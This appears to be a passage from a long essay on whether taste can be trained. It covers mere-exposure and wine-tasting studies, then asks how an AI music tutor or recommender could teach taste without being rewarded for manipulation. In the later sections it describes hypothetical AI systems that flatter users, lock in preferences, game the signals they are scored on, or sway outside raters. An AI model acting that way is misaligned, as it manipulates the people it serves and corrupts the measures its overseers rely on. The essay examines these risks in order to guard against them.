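People can also come to like something more just because they have encountered it before, even without any obvious learning. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, asked whether it helps keep famous paintings famous.

James Cutting assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same artist and similar in subject, style and usually date. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of the pictures and found 4,232 in 980 books. When 166 students said which picture in each pair they liked better, they chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time, although they claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures. Students who had studied art history showed the same preference as those who hadn't.

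The students may have preferred the more reproduced paintings because those paintings were better, which could also be why editors reproduced them more often. Cutting also tested children aged six to nine, who chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. He took this as evidence for exposure, since children have seen few Impressionist paintings. But seeing which of two Monets is better may also take some experience, so this result doesn't rule out quality as the explanation.

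His last experiment is stronger evidence, because he controlled the exposure himself. At the start of each of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less reproduced picture of each pair appeared four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time. The earlier class, which had seen no such slides, chose it 57% of the time for the same 51 pairs.

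So a few seconds of extra looking, spread over a term, apparently eliminated the advantage of the better-known paintings, but didn't clearly reverse it, since 48% is close to an even split. Cutting also compared two classes taught two years apart instead of assigning students at random, though the shift went the same way in 41 of the 50 pairs that changed. The students probably didn't learn to see much in eight seconds. If this is a conditioned preference, educated adults acquire such preferences easily and without noticing.

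Cutting argued that exposure inside and outside the classroom could explain all his results, but he conceded that quality might also play a part. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to a critic, he explains that he left quality out of his theory because he had no idea how to measure it. He lists exposure as one of six forces behind a canon, along with others such as early purchases by collectors and publicity from museums.

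### The more they saw of Kinkade

All of Cutting's pictures were by admired painters. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues asked what happens when the pictures are poor. They compared Thomas Kinkade, an American who sold glowing landscapes as the "Painter of Light", with John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter. The Millais landscapes were little known and roughly matched Kinkade's in subject and colour.

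According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings with varying frequency in classes over seven weeks. They then rated how much they liked each of the 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

The students did not come to like the Kinkades more, as they should have if exposure alone bred liking. Aaron Meskin and his co-authors suggest that repeated viewing let the students see how garish the colours were and how stale the imagery was. Meskin compares this to a badly made pint of ale, which may seem fine at the first sip. Hume made a similar point about showy beauty. On this reading, the students' taste was selective, and repetition taught them something about the pictures.

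Accounts of the Millais result differ. The Tennessee statement reports no significant change, but in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, co-author Matthew Kieran says people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure. Both could be right if the ratings rose by an amount that chance could explain. A real rise would mean that repeated exposure made people like the good paintings more, as well as making them like the bad ones less.

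A larger problem is that somebody had to decide that Kinkade was bad, and the researchers relied mainly on their own judgement and that of critics. The Daily Beacon's *UT lecturer infers on art exposure tendencies* quotes another of the researchers, Margaret Moore, who raises this worry herself and calls quality "one reason" for the result. The students may also have grown bored with sugary colours without judging them bad, or Kinkade's cottages may become tiresome for reasons unrelated to merit.

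Cutting argues that one painter can't represent all bad art. He wants at least two bad painters and at least two good ones, all from the same period, with results that agree within each group and differ between the groups. Otherwise any difference between Kinkade and Millais could explain the result. First impressions might also matter more than quality. According to Cutting, Brickman and colleagues found in 1972 that the effect of repeatedly seeing abstract paintings depended on whether people's first response was favourable.

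*How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) proposes repeated exposure as a rough test of quality, since people should like a bad work less the more they see it. The team again had trouble choosing painters when they planned follow-up experiments online. They considered Armen Eloyan, whose paint one critic described as looking squeezed straight onto the canvas, but dropped him because they came to like his pictures. This was reasonable by their own test, but it is a risky way to choose materials. If researchers remove every supposedly bad painter they come to like, the remaining painters will tend to be those whose work becomes less appealing with repeated viewing, and the experiment will seem to confirm the rule whether or not it is true.

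The evidence from replications is limited. Cutting found the same preference for frequently reproduced pictures in two more groups of adults, at 57% and 58%, but his classroom result comes from a single class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022, revised July 2026) notes that recent work calls the evidence for mere exposure effects in general "mixed".

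The two experiments are compatible. Exposure may decide which of two works of similar quality people prefer, as in Cutting's pairs, yet fail to make them like a work that doesn't hold up to repeated viewing. Cutting accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art. Whether someone's liking has risen only for better works is therefore useful evidence about their own change in taste. If a listener's liking has risen for every jazz record she has heard, good or bad, repetition is a likely cause. But this test requires someone else's judgment of the records, and 57 students' responses to one painter's work don't show that the test is reliable.

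### A Sisley nobody has shown them

Both experiments tested people on pictures they had already seen. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, the philosopher Bence Nanay distinguishes coming to like a particular Sisley painting from coming to like Sisley's paintings in general. He found no experiment on exposure to art that had tested the second, although it is much closer to what people mean by a change in taste. His example of the second is film critics who grew up on Antonioni and Bergman in the 1960s and now admire Béla Tarr, whose compositions are similar.

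Liking that transfers from familiar pictures to new ones doesn't prove that a taste was trained, because repeated exposure can produce the same transfer with no apparent gain in judgment. Cutting cites a 2000 experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which repeated exposure to particular Chinese characters or polygons made people like those shapes more. It also made them like unseen shapes of the same kind more, though the effect was smaller.

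The ability has to transfer to new works, then, as well as the liking. Suppose students spend a term with Sisley's landscapes, then rate unfamiliar landscapes, half by Sisley and half by Pissarro, and sort them by painter. A student who can pick out the new Sisleys has learned something about Sisley, even if she prefers Pissarro. If she rates the Sisleys highly but can't pick them out, she has probably just come to like river scenes.

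Nanay's review also makes exposure harder to distinguish from learning. People who repeatedly saw a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit came to like rabbits more, but only if they had seen it as a rabbit. In another experiment, the exposure effect disappeared when people hadn't attended to the object. So the effect of mere exposure seems to depend on what people perceive in a thing, and some of what looks like conditioning may be an early stage of perceptual learning.

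### Three pours from one bottle

If a judge's score reflects the wine itself, it shouldn't change much when the judge tastes the same wine again. In 2008, Robert Hodgson reported on judges at a large American wine competition who unknowingly received three samples from the same bottle in a flight of 30 wines. Only about one judge in ten kept the three scores within a single medal class.

Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, applied a measure that allows for lucky agreement, called Cohen's kappa. In its simplest form it is

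κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge who gives the same medal twice 80% of the time, when chance would produce 50%, scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Hodgson used a weighted version of this score, which gives partial credit for near misses, and suggested that an expert should score at least 0.7. Fewer than 30% of the judges in the two studies he examined did.

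Competitions also disagree with one another. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes an analysis of 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal in at least one, but 84% of those won nothing in another. Chance could produce that many gold medalists. If four competitions each gave gold to a random 15% of entries, about 48% (1 − 0.85⁴) of the wines entered in all four would win at least one gold.

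Panels may disagree because their tastes differ, which wouldn't be a failing. A judge who rates the same wine inconsistently is harder to excuse, although anyone's palate might tire in a long session, and a wine can seem different after a sweeter one. Hodgson's results are stronger evidence against trusting a single medal than against training itself, since he didn't compare trained judges with novices.

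Consistency can't prove that a taste is trained. A Dutch patient who came to love Johnny Cash while his brain stimulators were running was consistent in that taste for years, and people who dislike a food that once made them ill are consistent too. Inconsistency is better evidence that a taste isn't trained. If a listener gives the same recording 9 on Monday and 3 on Thursday, her scores may reflect her week more than the recording.

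### What the price does to the wine

Goldstein and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment by Plassmann and others in which people tasted the same wine under different price tags. They reported more pleasure at the higher price, and the brain scans were consistent with their reports. In a similar experiment with beer containing a little vinegar, people who learned about the vinegar before drinking liked the beer less than people who learned afterwards. Knowing about the vinegar therefore seems to have changed how the beer tasted to them, not just how they thought they should rate it.

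Blind tasting removes such cues. Goldstein and colleagues analysed 6,175 ratings by 506 volunteers, who between them tasted 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. Everyone rated each wine from 1 (bad) to 4 (great), and these equations fit the results best:

untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

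trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each tenfold rise in price has the same effect.

| Predicted rating | $10 bottle | $100 bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tasters | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Trained tasters | 2.10 | 2.30 |

Untrained tasters liked the expensive wines slightly less than the cheaper ones. Trained tasters seem to have liked the expensive wines more, though the evidence for that preference is weak (p = 0.095). The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger (p = 0.015), and the difference grew when the researchers kept only wines costing $6 to $15. But price and training together explain only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

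The trained tasters couldn't see the price, so they must have been responding to something in the wine. That is evidence against the theory that they only pretend to like what costs more. But the expensive wines may not have been better, because a course could teach people to enjoy whatever style happens to sell at a high price. Training may not have caused the difference either, since, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, people with unusual palates may be the ones who sign up for courses.

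Training doesn't make anyone immune to cues. In a 2001 experiment, Gil Morrot, Frédéric Brochet and Denis Dubourdieu gave 54 wine students in Bordeaux a white wine dyed red, and the students described it with words normally used for red wine. Their mistake was understandable, since colour is usually an excellent guide to the kind of wine. A cue that is irrelevant in an experiment may be useful everywhere else. Knowing that a picture belongs to a certain tradition, for example, can help a viewer see it properly.

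Testing whether a preference resists cues such as a label or price is better at telling taste from snobbery than at telling a trained taste from a conditioned one. People who came to prefer a drink because it contained stimulants would still choose its flavour in a blind test, because they had been conditioned to like the flavour itself.

### Can the taster say why?

A trained taster should be able to point to what she likes. Goldstein and colleagues describe a 2007 test of this, in which Weil again gave people three glasses and also asked them to match a critic's descriptions to the two wines. About half found the odd glass. Of those, about half matched the descriptions correctly, as expected from guessing.

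By the earlier formula, about 25 of every 100 tasters could tell the wines apart, and another 25 found the odd glass by luck. If everyone who could tell them apart had also understood the critic, and the lucky ones had guessed, about 75% of these successful tasters would have matched the descriptions. The actual share was lower, which suggests that even people who noticed a difference couldn't connect it with the critic's words, though the critic's descriptions may be at fault.

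People's own explanations are also unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that people often invent their reasons for liking something after the fact, and that concentrating on reasons can make them worse judges. If Sibley is right that no list of features guarantees that something is delicate, we should expect many good judges to struggle to explain their judgments. Someone who explains a judgment fluently may only be repeating a description they have read, such as the one on a wine label.

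A better test would be to change the feature and check whether the verdict changes. If a listener says she loves a track for its bass line, an engineer could replace the bass with a duller part and play her both versions without saying what is different. If she likes them equally, the bass line probably wasn't what moved her. If she prefers the original, that is good evidence for her stated reason. A listener who couldn't have named the bass line might also pass this test.

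### Bourdieu's objection

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu would have doubted that trained and conditioned tastes differ much. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys from the 1960s to show that French people's tastes in music, pictures and food closely followed their education and social class. He argued that people absorb these tastes at home and at school until they feel natural. In his view, admiring a painting's composition, and not just its subject, depends on a code that some families teach their children, who can then look down on people who never learned it. If he is right, a trained taste is a conditioned one with more prestige, and the six signs measure how well someone has absorbed the habits of a particular class.

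Much of this is hard to deny. Somebody chose to teach students to tell Burgundies apart rather than brands of crisps. The Kinkade experiment is open to the same suspicion, because a university is where Bourdieu would expect people to have learned to scorn mass-produced pictures of cottages. Blind tasting doesn't answer him either, because he didn't think people were pretending. If class habits shape what people enjoy, they would still do so with the label removed.

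But an ability can have a social origin and still be an ability. Children learn arithmetic at school, and richer children often learn it better, but whether an answer is right doesn't depend on who gives it. A taster who picks the odd glass 25 times out of 30 can perceive a difference, however she learned to do it. Bourdieu's theory could explain why she took the course, but it could explain her correct answers only if it allowed that she had learned something about wine.

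Meskin and colleagues reply to a more extreme sceptic, who thinks that people's judgements of art reflect little besides chance encounters and social pressure. They argue that this sceptic can't simply appeal to Cutting's results, because in their own experiment it mattered which pictures people saw. This answers someone who thinks familiarity explains everything, but Bourdieu could still say that the students' upbringing had determined how familiarity would affect them.

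The objection is strongest against selectivity, where somebody must first say which works are good, and weakest against discrimination. One could test how far it reaches by comparing people trained in different traditions. If tasters from two wine schools could detect the same differences but ranked the wines in opposite orders, their rankings would look more like local custom than their perception would. If their rankings also agreed, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to class or school. Even then, Bourdieu would be right that a trained taste doesn't make its owner superior to a neighbour who prefers Kinkade.

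### Testing Finley

The video company's records would show that Finley now watches a lot of jazz, but not how much Finley has learned, if anything. The six signs suggest what else to measure.

| Sign | A test for Finley | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Pick the odd one out of three short clips, one with an altered part | Low |
| Transfer | Repeat this with players and styles the app never recommended | Low |
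| Consistency | Rate some clips twice, weeks apart, without being told | Very low |
| Resistance to cues | Rate clips with and without a popularity count | Low, but false counts would deceive Finley |
| Selectivity | Rate strong and weak performances after several hearings | High, because outside judges must grade them |
| Matching reasons | Say what is good about a track, then rate a version without it | High, because someone must alter each track |

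The discrimination test can be run on one person in a quarter of an hour, using thirty sets of three ten-second clips. Someone who guesses will get about 10 right and reach 15 less than 5% of the time, so a score of 15 or more would be fair evidence that Finley can hear the difference. Using unfamiliar players would test whether the skill transfers in the same session.

The selectivity test could be easier to run if it didn't require deciding who plays well. The app could take a good solo and put its phrases in the wrong order, or play it against the wrong chords. A listener who enjoys the altered version as much as the original may love the sound of a saxophone and the mood of a late-night club, but isn't yet following the solo. These changes would harm some modern jazz less than other jazz, so the solo would need to be chosen carefully.

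These tests could show what the recommender contributed only if Finley had also taken them before the videos started. Weeks of listening will teach most people something, so the company would also need a comparison group who heard the same number of hours of jazz chosen at random. If that group did as well as Finley on the clips but liked jazz less, the recommender's choices would have added to Finley's fondness for jazz but not to Finley's ability to hear it, at least as far as the test could detect.

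A company might also reward its recommender for producing these signs, which would make them less trustworthy. A system scored on consistency could narrow Finley's listening until every verdict was predictable. One scored on reasons could teach Finley to praise the bass line whatever was playing, and one scored on selectivity could teach contempt for whichever players the test treated as bad. Odd-one-out scores on recordings Finley hasn't heard are harder to inflate, because raising them across many kinds of jazz would require teaching Finley to hear the differences. Even then, the system might drill Finley on altered bass parts, because those were in the test, and teach nothing about phrasing.

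## Can a system teach taste without being rewarded for manipulation?

Designers can reward a recommender for signs that people are learning, but it may then produce those signs without teaching people. Designers can also change whose judgement the score depends on, or limit what the system may do to raise it. For each design, we need to know whether it removes the reward for manipulating people and whether it still lets the system teach them.

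Suppose an AI music tutor gives a woman three lessons. In each one it can play the pop songs she already likes, play a string quartet and honestly point out what the instruments are doing, or play a quartet and flatter her ear. Guided listening gives her a trained taste by the next lesson. Flattery gives her a taste for quartets that come with compliments. Pop songs leave her taste as it was. These are her invented scores for one lesson:

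| Her taste | Pop songs | Guided quartet | Quartet with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Trained | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Flattered | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If the tutor adds up her reactions as they occur, it does best by flattering her every time, which scores 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 points, while guided listening scores 20. If it instead scores all three lessons by her final taste, flattery still does better, with 30 points to 27. Carroll and colleagues compare six other objectives that might do better.

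### Scoring by the taste she started with

The simplest remedy is to let her original preferences judge everything:

U_initial = Σ R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here θ₀ is her state of mind at the start. Three lessons of pop songs now score 15, flattery 12 and guided listening 6. The tutor gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it also never teaches her anything. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, a term they borrow from worries that advanced AI could freeze the values of whole societies.

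Lock-in can involve active interference. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps a human player in the cooking game Overcooked. The player at first enjoys only delivering finished plates, but doing any task makes the player enjoy it more. Putting a single onion in a pot would raise the player's enjoyment of onion work from 0 to ½ on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot scored by the player's original taste therefore does best by blocking the player's way to the pot, even when the onion would help the team.

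Lock-in can also preserve a taste that somebody implanted. If a system first learned Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would convert him again whenever he recovered. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him a convert in the meantime.

This objective also doesn't guarantee that the system leaves people's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. He would hate being a poet. An assistant scored by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and then keeps him there. Once he was an unhappy poet, he would score each further step at −10, but the total doesn't include those scores.

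### The taste she would have had anyway

A designer could avoid freezing her taste by following the path it would have taken without the tutor:

U_natural = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This weights the score she would give in each possible state of mind by the chance that she would have been in that state at that time if the system had done nothing. Suppose a friend has an even chance of training her ear before the third lesson. A guided quartet in that lesson then scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, and pop songs score ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5. The tutor will play the quartet, so it can keep pace with her likely progress, but it will never get ahead of it. It would also still push Derek into poetry, because his ambition would have survived without interference. As Ashton and Franklin object, designs of this kind also ignore whether the user would welcome a change.

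One could instead forbid influence altogether. The tutor would add up her reactions as they occur, but could use only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Taken literally, this leaves a small loophole, because the sequence ends with the taste she brings to the last lesson and the tutor could still flatter her during that lesson. Extending the ban to the taste she leaves with would stop flattery completely, but it would also stop guided listening. The tutor couldn't even keep her from drifting into a habit she hated, because doing so would change what would otherwise have happened.

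A less drastic option is to optimise one step at a time, so that at each t the system maximises only R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). This rules out a slow campaign to change her taste, but it still rewards clickbait, and it would also reward flattery that she enjoyed from the first minute.

### A standard from outside

The designer could also choose one state of mind, θ*, and let it judge everything:

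U_privileged = Σ R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This resembles proposals to serve what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. For music, θ* might be the taste of someone like Hume's good judge. If we use the trained taste in the table as the standard, guided listening scores 27, pop songs 12 and flattery 0, so the tutor chooses guided listening.

But the designer had to decide that the trained taste was the right standard. A designer who mistook the flattered taste for the better one would get a tutor that flattered at every lesson. A guided quartet also earns 9 points by the trained standard even if the student learns nothing from it, so the tutor has no reason to find explanations that work for her.

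### A veto for every possible self

The most cautious of the six objectives, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing a standard. It permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as well as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total that a person in state θ would expect to give policy π. The system must choose a passing policy such that any other passing policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another version.

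The rule does sometimes permit influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors think staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore persuade Taylor to take either path.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Showing him conspiracy theories even once scores 110 points lower than leaving him alone, judged by his original preferences, and nothing the system does later can make up for that by the same measure. The music tutor has the same problem. Replacing pop songs with one guided quartet scores 3 points lower by the woman's original taste, and no better lesson is available to make up the loss. Each further taste she could acquire adds another possible veto. The authors suggest that if only inaction passes,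 designers might ask whether to build the system at all. That seems too harsh on music tutors, since most schools would fail the same test.

Requiring unanimity doesn't rule out manipulation either. In an admittedly rather implausible example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. Every version of Charlie rates this outcome at least as highly as inaction, so the rule permits frightening him. Yet the anxious Charlie rates his new situation −5, while the original Charlie would have rated it 0.

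### The tutor under all six

The table shows what the tutor would do under each objective, assuming her taste would have stayed the same without the tutor. In the last column, she enjoys flattery from the start, so flattery scores 6 instead of 4 by her original taste.

| Who or what judges | If she first scores flattery at 4 | If she first scores flattery at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | Plays pop | Flatters |
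| The taste she would have had anyway | Plays pop | Flatters |
| Her current taste, with a ban on influence | Plays pop | Plays pop |
| Her current taste, one step at a time | Plays pop | Flatters |
| A privileged standard: the trained taste | Teaches | Teaches |
| A privileged standard: the flattered taste | Flatters | Flatters |
| Every taste she could have, each with a veto | Plays pop | Plays pop |

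The ban and the veto stop flattery in both columns, and they also prevent teaching. The trained standard allows teaching, but only because the designer has already decided which of the two new tastes is better.

These results depend partly on her reluctance. Suppose she is curious and gives guided quartets 6 points from the beginning, with flattery back at 4. The tutor would then teach whether it used her original taste, the taste she would have had anyway or one-step optimisation, and the veto would allow it. It's much easier to design a tutor for someone who already enjoys learning. But because the veto compares whole policies, good lessons can offset a bad one. It would also allow two guided lessons followed by one of flattery, which total 16 points by her original taste, against 15 for pop.

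### Asking how she wants to change

None of the six objectives accounts for how she would like her taste to change. In their call for a science of preference change, Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one's preferences should be from "preference-change preferences", which are about how one's preferences form. For example, a man may want to like opera and be happy to take a course, yet object to an app that plays arias under pictures of his children.

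Such preferences could be part of the score. Before the lessons begin, the woman says how many points she would take off for being changed by flattery. If the rest of the score is the sum of her reactions, flattery earns 24 points minus this penalty and guided listening earns 20, so any penalty above 4 makes the tutor choose guided listening. If she enjoys flattery from the start, the penalty has to exceed 6. The designer doesn't need to decide that a trained taste is better, because the woman has ranked the methods herself.

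The questions would need to be fairly specific. Franklin and colleagues propose that people's preferences change through what they do, what they are able to do and how their surroundings present their choices. They cite evidence that people tend to prefer activities they find easier. A tutor could therefore ask a learner whether she minds if it changes her taste by getting her into the habit of listening, by training her ear, or by putting quartets at the top of her screen. Many people would probably accept ear training more readily than the screen placement.

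It also matters whether the questions concern the present or the future. Ashton and Franklin point out that someone with a guilty pleasure needn't want to lose it. A woman embarrassed by her love of power ballads may still be horrified if a system meant to help her takes that love away.

The tutor still has to know which method changed her. If it praises her for noticing the viola, and she then hears the viola better and also enjoys the praise, a penalty can't cleanly separate the two effects. The tutor could also change her preferences about change before it changes her taste. Designers could prevent this by recording those preferences once and never updating them, but then she couldn't revise them. Ashton and Franklin think that preferences about preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their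 wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness could change that wish too. A reasonable compromise would be to have someone other than the tutor ask her again every year.

### Four limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran instead propose four limits, in addition to their endorsement constraint, on how a system may pursue its estimate of a person's well-being.

**Coherence.** People have short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and broad values. The system mustn't set these too much against one another:

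J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how far the layers disagree about what to do at time t, and s_t is the situation, including what the person believes. γ can give later conflicts less weight, and ε_coh is the total conflict allowed. A tutor that kept a student up the whole night before an exam she cared about by playing music she loved would quickly reach that limit.

Learning a taste can also involve inner conflict. Daniel's wants and aspirations conflicted for as long as he was learning to love jazz. Elsa's cult might cause little conflict if its drugs removed every wish that conflicted with jazz. A low limit on inner conflict could therefore forbid Daniel's way of learning and allow the cult's drugs.

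**Bounded influence.** This constraint limits how far the system moves someone's preferences from where a baseline policy, π₀, would have taken them:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

Here d measures distance and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose we rate a woman's liking for quartets from 0 to 10. Without the tutor, her rating would stay at 1, but with the tutor it rises by half a point a week and reaches 7 after twelve weeks. The weekly gaps between the two ratings are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 6, which add up to 39.

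Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. If δ_max were 1, this tutor would break the rule in the third week, although her taste never moved by more than half a point in a week. A limit on speed would have to compare each week with the one before. Either form of the constraint measures the amount of change, not the kind. A flatterer who also took her from 1 to 7 in twelve weeks would get the same 39.

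**Accurate beliefs.** Some preferences rest on factual beliefs, and the system mustn't make those beliefs less accurate:

E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t) for every belief b that shapes the person's preferences

Kanwal and Tran mention their own earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. The constraint covers only facts. The tutor may not say that every critic loves a recording if half of them hate it, or tell a woman with an ordinary ear that she has a rare one.

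It wouldn't stop the tutor from playing a singer's songs over pictures of the pupil's summer holiday, which needn't give her any false beliefs. It might also catch some honest teaching. Teachers often begin with a simplification, such as saying that the first violin has the tune, and this may leave a pupil who knew nothing with a slightly false belief for a week.

When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open rather than commit them to its best guess. Kanwal and Tran describe this idea without giving a formula. They count options in the person's mind as well as in the world, so keeping pop songs available isn't enough if a listener can no longer enjoy them. A tutor could keep her options open by teaching several kinds of music, leaving her alone some evenings, and sometimes letting her form an opinion first. But Hume thought that learning to compare works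 spoils some pleasures. If he was right, no tutor can keep every option open.

Together, the constraints would stop much crude manipulation. But if a system can raise its estimate of her well-being by flattering her, it still gains by doing so as much as the constraints permit. The amount they permit depends on ε_coh, B and δ_max. The paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments and leaves these values open.

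### Compared with whom?

The figure of 39 depends on comparing the tutor with no tutor. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the better comparison. If a human teacher would also have brought the woman from 1 to 7 at half a point a week, the AI tutor's influence falls to zero.

Using the human teacher as the baseline also captures lock-in. A system that plays her pop songs for twelve weeks has no influence on her compared with having no tutor, but its influence is the full 39 compared with the human teacher, because it has kept her from changing as she otherwise would have. A designer worried about people like George, whose assistant only suggests hobbies that fit his present values, would want to count this influence.

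But the measure treats all departures from the baseline alike. If the human teacher would have moved her by only a quarter of a point a week, the AI tutor's better results would count as 19.5 points of influence. A system that flattered her exactly as much as the teacher did would count as having no influence.

Someone also has to choose which teacher to use as the baseline. Elsa's cult had human instructors, and using one of them would excuse everything the cult did. A designer could instead use the average of what several respected teachers achieve, or what pupils and teachers agree a good teacher would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour something like this for assistants in general. They count practising an art to appreciate it better as a way of voluntarily changing one's values, and think a good assistant should let people's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. When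 two options are hard to compare, it should help the person choose without pretending to know which is best. That would be a sensible standard for a tutor whose pupil is deciding between jazz and Bartók, but we can't determine whether the tutor met it by measuring distance from a baseline.

A baseline of no intervention can also preserve a bad situation. Kanwal and Tran say that it doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where a person's current path is already harmful. If a listener's current app is making her miserable, the taste she would have developed without a new system is a poor guide to what that system should protect.

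### Judges the tutor never taught

A tutor can't raise its score by changing its pupil if the pupil doesn't do the scoring. The designer could have outsiders who have never used the tutor rate recordings of its lessons, train the tutor on those ratings, and replace the raters often.

Something like this already happens when chatbots are trained. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate answers usually judge whether they meet a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. Outsiders could likewise judge whether a lesson was honest and clear. The tutor would then have a reason to influence the outsiders, as Carroll and colleagues warn, but a judge who sees only one lesson is harder to change than a pupil who returns every week for a year.

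But outsiders may be unable to hear what the lesson was about. If they share the pupil's original taste, they will give pop songs 5 points and quartets 2, and the tutor will stop playing quartets, which is the same result as scoring the music by her original taste.

The designer could recruit judges who learned to appreciate quartets from other teachers. This is probably the best arrangement for established kinds of music. It privileges those judges' standard, including any prejudices they got from their teachers, but at least the tutor didn't cause those prejudices.

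Suppose a system composes music in a new style, with patterns that take months to hear, so that only listeners it has taught can appreciate it. Those listeners may be hearing something wonderful, or they may just have got used to it. Uninfluenced judges hear noise, so if the designer trusts only them, no difficult new style could score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that for judgements of harm, it can help to choose the people whom the harm would affect most, since they often know more about it. That approach is harder to apply to the new style, because the listeners who know it best are the ones whose judgement is in doubt.

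Independent judges also become scarce if a system is popular. If 30% of listeners use it, a panel of 12 people chosen at random has a 1.4% chance of including no users (0.7¹²). The designer can screen users out, but the remaining judges will have heard the same songs from friends who use the system.

Newcomers can still do part of the judging. Someone who dislikes quartets can check whether the viola entered when the tutor said it did, or mark a test in which the pupil picks out an altered part. The designer could reward the tutor for accurate remarks and for what its pupils learn to hear, but not for their enjoyment. The tutor would then have no incentive to make them like the music, though they might come to like it anyway. Nor would it be rewarded for noticing that they were miserable, so someone would have to monitor that separately.

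### What developers tell their models

General-purpose assistants also talk to people about music and books, and their developers have written rules on influencing users. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and to appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough check, Anthropic says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also regards flattery as corrosive and supporting a person's growth as a form of care. It wants Claude not to encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection.

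In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids them to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. It also tells them not to be sycophantic and to give people who ask about their own work constructive criticism rather than automatic praise, which is good advice for anyone teaching taste.

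These rules deal mainly with beliefs, decisions and dependence, and barely cover what people come to enjoy. They still separate the music tutor's methods fairly well. The tutor could comfortably tell a pupil, "I played the viola part alone so that you would notice it," but would find it harder to say, "I praised your ear so that you would like Bartók."

They help less with changes that nobody intends. An assistant might give a listener honest, well-explained recommendations every evening for a year, each close to something she had enjoyed before and none embarrassing to disclose, and still leave her with much narrower tastes.
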